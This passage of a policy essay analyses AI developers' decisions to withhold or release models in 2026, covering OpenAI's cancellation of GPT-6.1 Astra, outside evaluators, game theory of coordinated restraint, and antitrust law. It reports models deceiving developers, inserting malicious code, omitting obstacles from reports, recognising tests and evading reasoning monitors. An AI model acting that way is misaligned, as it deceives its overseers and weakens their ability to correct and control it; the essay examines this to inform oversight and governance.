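It is also doubtful that a published commitment caused the cancellation. Neither OpenAI's framework nor its August promise to demand stronger evidence set a numerical limit on deception. OpenAI's leaders could probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra with extra monitoring and argued that they had kept every promise. The case is therefore better evidence of their judgment in September 2026 than of the power of written commitments.

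### The model that stayed on sale

On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute published its report on the unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, Astra had invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects.

OpenAI's own tests before the release had suggested the opposite. The company reused the hardest tasks from the evaluation during which its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of the simulations, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

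The two sets of results can both be right. A model may learn to leave one kind of target alone without learning why it should, and still attack another kind. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports its safety tests, to clarify which tests it had built after training and to acknowledge that seeing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

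OpenAI kept Astra on sale. Before the launch, it had justified the release partly by citing a second layer of protection, monitors that read Astra's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. That defence is fair if the monitors catch most bad behaviour. But Transformer, a publication about AI policy, pointed out at the launch that by OpenAI's own account Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models and could alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information.

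The two models were also at different stages. OpenAI's promises, like most in the industry, apply mainly before a model is released. Once customers have built products on a model, withdrawing it breaks those products and implies that the company was wrong to sell it. Evidence that was apparently not enough to get Astra withdrawn in September might have delayed its release in August. A promise to withdraw a model if outside tests produced particular results would partly address this problem, because the company would have to weigh the consequences of withdrawal in advance.

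### What happened next

OpenAI planned to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra while working on the faults that had stopped the release. On 26 October it published test results for another model with the same version number, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that these included tests of whether the model respected warnings and avoided deceiving users.

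GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI advertised better results on demanding professional work at lower cost. According to Mowshowitz's review of the safety results, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

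Omitting obstacles is a form of dishonesty, and dishonesty was part of the reason OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives "blocker deception" its own page. It mainly compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the model then on sale, so it doesn't show how much of the cancelled model's deception OpenAI had removed. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which scored worse than GPT-6 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about the same. This suggests that, in practice, OpenAI required a new model to score about as well as the one already on sale.

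A standard like that has some value because it stops a company's models from becoming less aligned. But it accepts the existing level of misalignment, and the same rate of bad behaviour does more damage as models become more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had sold that met the company's "High" threshold for speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading, so he takes a score similar to an earlier model's as a sign that alignment has worsened.

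OpenAI put more emphasis on controls around the model. The day after the launch, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training takes place without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds. These measures address the July break-in more directly than dishonesty, because a model can hide a failure from its user without internet access.

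### How long developers hold back

On 9 June 2026, two months after restricting Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI had also held back a model in 2019, when it at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would misuse it.

| Model | Main reason for holding back | What followed | Time between |
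|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Misuse | Full release in November 2019 | About nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | General release of Fable 5, with safeguards | About two months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hacking ability | Release with stronger safeguards | About four weeks after OpenAI announced the slowdown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and overstepping | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra | Between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned date |

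In all four cases the developer sold or published the same model, or one at least roughly as capable, within a year. Only GPT-6.1 Astra was held back mainly because of its alignment. A delay of a few weeks does little to weaken the deployment premise unless the developer uses it to fix the fault. Anthropic's restricted release gave defenders time to repair software before attackers got similar tools. Extra weeks help much less with a misaligned agent if nobody knows how to remove the misalignment, or if new training only teaches the agent to hide it.

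### Checking whether companies keep their word

Outsiders can check some promises from public documents. In 2025 a team led by Jennifer Wang scored sixteen companies on the White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average was a little over 50%, and the average for protecting model weights was 17%. The team could score only what companies had disclosed, so a low score might mean that a company had broken a promise or that it had not disclosed how it was keeping it.

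Whether a developer has kept a commitment can depend on how the commitment is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required for models highly skilled at hacking. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Under either reading, the company that interpreted the rule had also written and applied it.

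Evaluators with inside access can learn more, but usually on the company's terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies, any of which could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. Participants could also redact non-public information about themselves, and the report omits some interesting supporting details without an explicit note. However, METR sent participants the draft to notify them, not to seek their approval. METR disclosed these conditions, which helps readers judge the report, but outsiders cannot tell what the missing details would have added.

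An outside test can still change a product. SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It found that an early version, with a separate layer of filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of dangerous biological orders. SecureBio told OpenAI four days after getting access, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. OpenAI could fix this misuse problem in days, but if a test showed that a model deceives its overseers, the problem would be much harder to fix before a launch date three weeks away.

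### Evaluators inside the companies

In October and November 2026, both leading developers gave outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had let outside teams test early versions of its models, and for GPT-5 those tests covered deception and evading oversight. The new assessors also examine safeguards and monitoring, work on site in a secure environment and talk to employees, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though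 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Resident evaluators can find things that a visitor would miss, and six people who can read internal documents and question staff are much harder to mislead than a journalist. Their presence also makes a broken promise more likely to become public, which raises the developer's expected cost of breaking it. In the earlier example, if the chance that outsiders notice rises from 50% to 90%, the cost needed to deter the hypothetical firm falls from $8 billion to about $4.4 billion.

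However, the comparison with banks makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. METR can publish a worrying report, but it can't delay a release, and it is there at the developer's invitation. A delayed report also matters more here than in banking, because a new model may come out before people learn what was wrong with the old one. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it announced its assessors, so a later model will probably be the first real test of the arrangement.

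### Who should make the decision?

Jackson, who thinks no company should make such decisions, points out that the public has to trust OpenAI to repair the base model and to keep the repaired version from escaping from tests. That trust is hard to justify given OpenAI's record on security and disclosure over the summer.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Its training halts and the cancellation support that reply. Robinson's departure is still troubling, because outsiders depend on the reports he oversaw to judge whether the company keeps its promises.

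On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies. A wave of resignations would give the companies a reason to be less reckless, since they compete fiercely for good researchers. It would also remove the people most likely to argue for cancelling the next model like GPT-6.1 Astra. Whether a particular employee should leave may depend on whether their objections ever change a decision, which they can judge much better than the public can.

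OpenAI has advocated outside checks on developers, including government evaluations before release and international standards for deciding when development "should slow or stop". On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for safety standards that all developers would share. Under such standards, a developer would lose less by waiting only if its rivals also followed them.

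## Agreements among rival developers to hold back

A developer that alone holds back an agent whose alignment is in doubt may lose customers to its rivals, one of which may soon sell an agent that is no safer. If all the leading developers wait together, customers have no rival to switch to and no such agent reaches them. Each developer might therefore be glad to wait as long as the others do. Several industry leaders took roughly this position in September 2026. By December their companies had signed two sets of voluntary commitments, and three of the companies were planning a standards body.

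### A game with two stable outcomes

The hypothetical firm from the first section waited once it trusted its competitors to wait, but such trust is hard to establish. Suppose firms A and B each have a capable agent whose alignment they doubt. Each can release its agent now or wait until it has fixed the fault. The table uses invented figures to show their expected profits in billions of dollars, after allowing for the risk of a failure, with A's profit first.

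| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A releases | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both firms wait, each makes $6 billion from a repaired agent. A firm that releases alone takes most of the early customers, but it makes only $5 billion because it bears the risk of a failure and loses some of those customers when its rival releases a better agent. If both release, each makes $3 billion, and a firm that withdrew while its rival stayed in the market would make only $1 billion. Both outcomes are therefore stable, since neither firm gains by changing course alone, although both would prefer to wait together. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

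Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B will wait. A then expects 6q + 1(1 − q) from waiting and 5q + 3(1 − q) from releasing, so waiting is better only if q is above two-thirds. If A is only 60% sure that B will wait, A releases. B may release for the same reason, even though both would prefer that neither did.

Inspectors can raise q by confirming that a rival has stopped. If they would also detect a breach within days, a firm that kept its word could respond before it lost many customers. If that raised the profit from waiting alone to $2 billion, A would need to be only 50% sure that B would hold back. A $1 billion penalty for releasing alone would have the same effect.

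Agreements are also easier to keep in small groups. Suppose developer A has four rivals, each 90% likely to wait, and a single release would spoil the agreement. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all four wait is about 66%, just under two-thirds. A would wait if it had only one such rival, but with four the risk that one of them releases is too high, so A releases.

Trust isn't always enough to make firms wait. If releasing alone brought in $7 billion instead of $5 billion, the firms would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do better by releasing, whatever the other did, and both would end up with $3 billion. A firm certain that its rival would wait would have the most to gain by releasing, and only a penalty of more than $1 billion would make waiting stable again. Which game AI developers are playing depends largely on how many customers a firm can win with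 a few weeks' head start, and how many of them it keeps.

The table also applies only if both firms see the danger. A firm convinced that its agent is safe may prefer that everyone release, and would then have little reason to want an agreement. This limit matters because the deployment premise is largely about firms that wrongly believe their agents are safe. An agreement could still restrain those firms if they signed it before they knew whose agent would fail, and if someone else ran the tests.

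### Earlier proposals

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield listed five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: they trust one another, they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates, they all suffer if nobody does, and each company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by defecting alone. Trust is q, and the other four conditions correspond to numbers in the table. The paper recommended joint safety research, more outside oversight, rewards for high standards, and correcting exaggerated beliefs about an AI race, since a firm that wrongly thinks its rivals are racing will race too.

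Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a more specific scheme for frontier developers, in five steps.

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability, and developers put precautions in place.
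5. Developers resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme has four versions. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree with one another to pause under set conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

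A company that finds a fault normally has a reason to keep quiet, because admitting it means stopping while its rivals carry on. The third step requires the rivals to stop as well, so the company has much less to lose by admitting the fault. It also gives a company that has fallen behind an incentive to fail a test deliberately and halt the leaders, though a single auditor would make that harder.

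Alaga and Schuett's scheme triggers a pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities, so it would need changes to deal with doubts about alignment. If one model can design a pathogen, rival models of similar size probably can too, and a general pause makes sense. But if a model deceives its users, the cause may be a mistake peculiar to its own training, and a rival whose model passed the same test will object to stopping. The break-ins of 2026 weaken that objection, since agents from four companies got into other people's systems. A sensible version might require rivals to check immediately for the same fault and to pause only if they find it.

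### From the July statement to the September essay

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted AI companies, itself included, to be ready for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. The following month 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

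They asked the American government to back international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown, and governments and companies could decide later whether to use the tools.

Even a request this modest can change how rival developers act. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A developer that would like to wait is more likely to wait once it learns that its rivals' senior scientists feel the same. Schulman also hoped that laboratories would start designing the coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

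According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), Altman told OpenAI's staff in early September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other laboratories, but that those laboratories might refuse.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published a plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought the pause that campaigners had wanted in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He believed researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

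The plan had three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to take regardless of what others did.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

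Three competitors responded the same day. Berkowitz quotes Elon Musk of SpaceXAI as writing "Dario is right" and Altman as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier". Altman also said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct but that "the details need working through". As Berkowitz quotes them, the posts set no speed, no date and no test that would oblige a company to stop.

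The quoted posts also did not contain the promise that the game requires, to wait if the others wait. A company risks little by making such a promise, since it binds nobody until everyone has made it, although competition law may have made the companies wary. Two months later, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one yet knew what pacing meant or how it would work. He distinguished pacing, which means choosing a speed and adjusting it as conditions change, from a pause, which stops progress.

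### Slower progress or a withheld agent

An agreement on pace limits how fast models improve. It would not necessarily keep a particular misaligned agent off the market.

If every developer had to wait 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, the developer of the log-deleting model could comply by keeping it out of AI research for three months, and could sell it to hospitals in the meantime. Conversely, developers could agree never to sell an agent that hides its actions from its overseers, but still improve their models as quickly as they liked.

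Pacing mostly affects the third premise of Carlsmith's argument, on how hard alignment is, because it gives researchers time to find better methods and tests. An agreement to withhold agents whose alignment is in doubt directly affects the deployment premise. The September plan was almost entirely about pace. The partial exception was that Amodei wanted outside evaluators to confirm that companies had taken enough time to align and safeguard their models. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on its own sixteen days later, and none of the September endorsements obliged its rivals to check their own models for the same fault.

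Withholding one agent should cost less than slowing a whole industry, since only one company loses sales, and only for a few weeks or months. But its rivals would profit from the delay, so unless they share the cost, they have no reason to want its test result to be fair. The developers would also need a common test of alignment, accurate enough that a company would accept a result that kept its own agent off the market.

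### Objections and replies

Sacks had a point when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, whether or not he was right to suspect that they wanted favourable regulation. A company that thinks its product may kill people should not need its competitors' permission to be careful. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. But a company that holds back alone makes the least money of any company in the table and may not make the world much safer, so its refusal to do so doesn't prove that it is insincere.

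On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law on frontier AI and announced steps his company, Anthropic, was taking on its own. Parekh (2026) describes two of them in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help to improve the next, and it is delaying the pretraining of its own next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic chose. The difference roughly indicates how much more restraint Anthropic says it would accept if its rivals had to match it.

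Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, Parekh reports. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning and other things may have moved the price. But there was no clear sign that investors objected to the delay, which suggests that a company that waits while its rivals go ahead may lose less than companies fear.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slower one. If everybody slows down equally, the leader stays in the lead. Amodei's essay gives some support to the suspicion that his proposal serves Anthropic's interests, because he recommends coordinated pacing partly because developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

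The same phrase describes what any workable agreement must offer, since companies will not join one that ruins them. Employees of companies that were behind also signed the July statement. A fair way to test the charge of capture is to look at which companies the limits bind. If a limit applied only above a certain capability, smaller rivals could catch up and Anthropic would lose much of its advantage, whereas a limit that required heavy paperwork from every developer would protect Anthropic. Karpf's worry is a good reason for a public authority to write the rules, and Amodei also wants a law.

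Developers outside the agreement are a more practical problem. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not expect their standards body to cover Meta or many open-model developers in its first round of evaluations, though its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. An agreement among three companies can work without the other developers while they are well behind. If open models lag by the estimated four to seven months, a joint halt of six weeks would end before anyone outside the agreement had an equivalent agent, but a halt of a year would give them plenty of time to build one.

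China poses a version of the same problem, and this objection is the most influential one in Washington. Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down, but he argues that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a fast one gives up relatively little strategic advantage and may improve safety a lot.

The China objection is weaker when applied to withholding a single agent. Holding back one product for a few weeks does not stop a company's research, and an agent that may deceive its operators is a doubtful asset in any rivalry. Longer and wider restraint has its own dangers. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that international restraint may concentrate power by centralising AI development, and may unwisely give up ground to authoritarian governments.

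### What the companies have agreed since September

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the three companies had already been collaborating on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight.

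*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body, whose name is tentative, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, and that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. 李 adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed a joint public-private regulator.

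The AI companies' planned body is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. American law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it. By late September, the AI companies had not set out any enforcement powers for their body. Without such powers, it could help with verification but would add no penalty beyond embarrassment.

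On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should assess the controls, and independent board members should make sure the company fixes any faults found.

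The accord explicitly covers alignment, and it includes Meta, which the planned standards body may not include at first. But none of the four layers forbids a company from selling a model with an unfixed fault. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could still adopt such a rule. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies' "accepting responsibility". Basu also cites a *New York Times* report from the same day that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins, which probably did not increase rivals' trust in the company's commitments.

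A White House group has since set a deadline for the third layer, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to a "human-centred approach", after talks that began with an invitation from King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). "Human-centred approach" is so broad that each company is left to decide what the phrase requires.

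OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's postponement of pretraining, the prominent delays of the autumn, were each decided by a single company. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nine weeks after Altman endorsed pacing. The release broke no agreed limit, because he had not promised to hold back any particular model.

A law could spare the companies from having to trust one another. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft from early December, is the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let the government's testing body limit how fast capabilities grow, and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The power to order emergency halts would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

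## Competition law and joint restraint

When leading firms agree to delay better products, they usually form an illegal cartel. Each firm saves the money it would have spent competing, and customers wait longer. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, with no exception for dangerous products.

Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements among competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, are illegal per se. The plaintiff need only prove that the agreement exists and caused a loss, and the defendants can't argue that it did more good than harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harmed competition, the defendants point to ways it helped competition, and the plaintiff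 can reply that a milder agreement would have helped as much.

Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their loss, and any one of the companies may have to pay the whole sum. Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years, though prosecutors reserve criminal charges for blatant cartels.

### Why safety is not a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics code forbade members to compete on price before a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy buildings and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so defendants may argue that a restraint helps competition but not that competition is itself dangerous.

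AI developers would want to argue that racing each other makes them release agents they don't yet know enough about. Under the 1978 decision, a judge could accept that this is true and still rule against them. One expert in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition specialists by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, thinks the decision arguably stops courts and agencies from trading off competition against safety at all.

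Developers can still argue that an agreement helps competition. A hospital can't inspect an agent's alignment itself, so it may not buy one. If a common test let buyers tell sound agents from doubtful ones, developers would sell more agents and compete on trustworthiness. This argument supports an agreement on testing, but not one to slow every developer down, because that would hold back sound agents too.

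### From shared findings to a speed limit

No American court is known to have ruled on an agreement about AI safety, so the risks in this table are estimates based on how courts have treated other industries.

| What rivals agree to do | Example | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety findings | One tells the others which training method taught its model to delete logs | Low, if they leave out prices and launch plans |
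| Use a common test | All test for deleted logs, and each decides alone what to do about the result | Fairly low |
| Use a common trigger | None sells an agent that fails the test | Moderate, and higher if the test favours the firms that wrote it |
| Delay together | None sells a new agent before 1 March | High |
| Limit the pace of development | None improves its models by more than a set amount each year | Highest |

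A common trigger for halting deployment carries more antitrust risk than a common test because the companies no longer decide separately whether to deploy. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer complained that gas utilities would not supply gas for its burner because a trade association had refused to certify the burner as safe, and that competitors influenced the association's tests. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. AI developers would be in a better position if their test were objective, public and run by outsiders.

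Courts have reason to be wary of joint delay, because companies allowed to delay a dangerous product together might also delay an expensive safeguard. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting it.

An agreement on a common trigger bears most directly on whether companies deploy agents whose alignment is in doubt. It is also much easier to defend under competition law than an agreement to limit pace, because a company whose agent passes the test can sell it at once.

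Competition law also makes it harder for rivals to build trust. A developer's most useful message to its rivals is that it will wait if they do. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes a market-leading AI company saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Lawyers might call such a statement an invitation to collude. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a conference call with analysts to offer its only rival a truce in a price war.

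### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google endorsed pacing, four named plaintiffs sued the companies in a class action in a federal court in California. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

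Huamani (2026), in a fuller version of the same article, adds that the complaint traces the alleged agreement back to the July statement by employees of frontier companies. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They also treat the danger as real, since their lead lawyer warned that AI could kill everyone if private deals among these companies governed its safety.

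The plaintiffs must first prove that an agreement existed. Competitors may lawfully act alike, even when each expects the others to do the same, as long as they don't agree to it. The posts of 12 September praised an essay and set no speed or date. Harm is also hard to show, because the defendants kept releasing models, including GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But if the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' private messages, which may be more specific than the posts. No ruling was publicly known by early December.

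### The request for an exemption

Amodei had foreseen the problem. His September essay calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says that they will need government support.

He suggested that officials either mediate or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", the Associated Press reports. The companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The narrow waiver would protect little beyond shared findings and common tests, whereas a coordinated slowdown is the riskiest agreement in the table.

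To accuse the companies of "moat-digging" is to say that they want to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, had made the same complaint on 15 September, stressing that it was his personal opinion. He said that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time are asking for barriers that protect them from challengers, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

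Republican senators Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz were blunter that day. Hawley said "Absolutely not", and Cruz advised companies that thought they were about to destroy the world to stop, according to a Politico report reposted by Mark (2026) in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from the left, called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

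Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable for a limit on pace, because such a limit could preserve the leaders' positions. It is less persuasive for a common trigger, because a newcomer could still sell an agent that passed the test. Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption is true of research, testing and withholding its own models, because none of these requires an agreement with a rival.

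### Lawful routes

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to sue. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, suggested this for the coalition of companies working with Claude Mythos, partly to keep the coalition from becoming a front for a cartel. Such letters often take months, but during the pandemic in 2020 the federal antitrust agencies promised answers within a week. Private plaintiffs, such as subscribers, could still sue despite a favourable letter.

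General guidance would help companies that have no specific plan to submit. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors at the end of the Biden administration without replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) noted this and asked the agencies to cover AI safety in any new version.

A standards body already has some protection. If it notifies the government, courts must judge its standard-setting under the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs collect only their actual loss. But the body must be open, balance different interests and allow appeals, and a body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might not meet those conditions. The protection also does not cover the companies that belong to the body.

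The government can supervise an agreement directly. The Defense Production Act lets the president authorise voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate. The Act could in principle cover a joint delay in deploying dangerous agents, but an administration that talks of AI companies trying to shut out competitors is unlikely to sponsor one.

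Congress could also write a narrow exemption. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in July 2026. According to a summary from Senator Schiff's office (2026), it would give developers a defence in court if they collaborated in good faith and only to address a defined AI security risk. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill covers "limited delays or restrictions", requires written notice to the Justice Department, and lets courts stop conduct that harms competition. The sponsors' main example is foreign companies copying American models, so developers might have to argue that deception by their own agent also counts as a security risk. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. No such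 exemption was known to have become law by early December.

A law requiring companies to hold back agents whose alignment is in doubt would remove most of the antitrust difficulty, because companies would be obeying Congress rather than an agreement among themselves. Competitors may lobby together for such a law without breaking the Sherman Act. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that even the subscribers suing the companies don't object to them asking for regulation.

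### Does fear of lawsuits already deter cooperation?

Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that harmed competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial collaboration. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that the damage is hard to see because it consists of projects companies never start. It cites an analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 joint safety evaluation, which covered only publicly released models. The analysis suggested that antitrust concerns may limit work on unreleased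 ones.

That example has another plausible explanation, since neither company would want to show its chief rival an unreleased product. By September 2026 both companies were also working openly with Google on safety and planning a standards body, despite the legal uncertainty. Fear of lawsuits has evidently not stopped them from cooperating on findings and tests. It may have discouraged them from agreeing to a delay, but the wish to keep selling would have discouraged that too, and outsiders can't tell the two effects apart.

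### The European position

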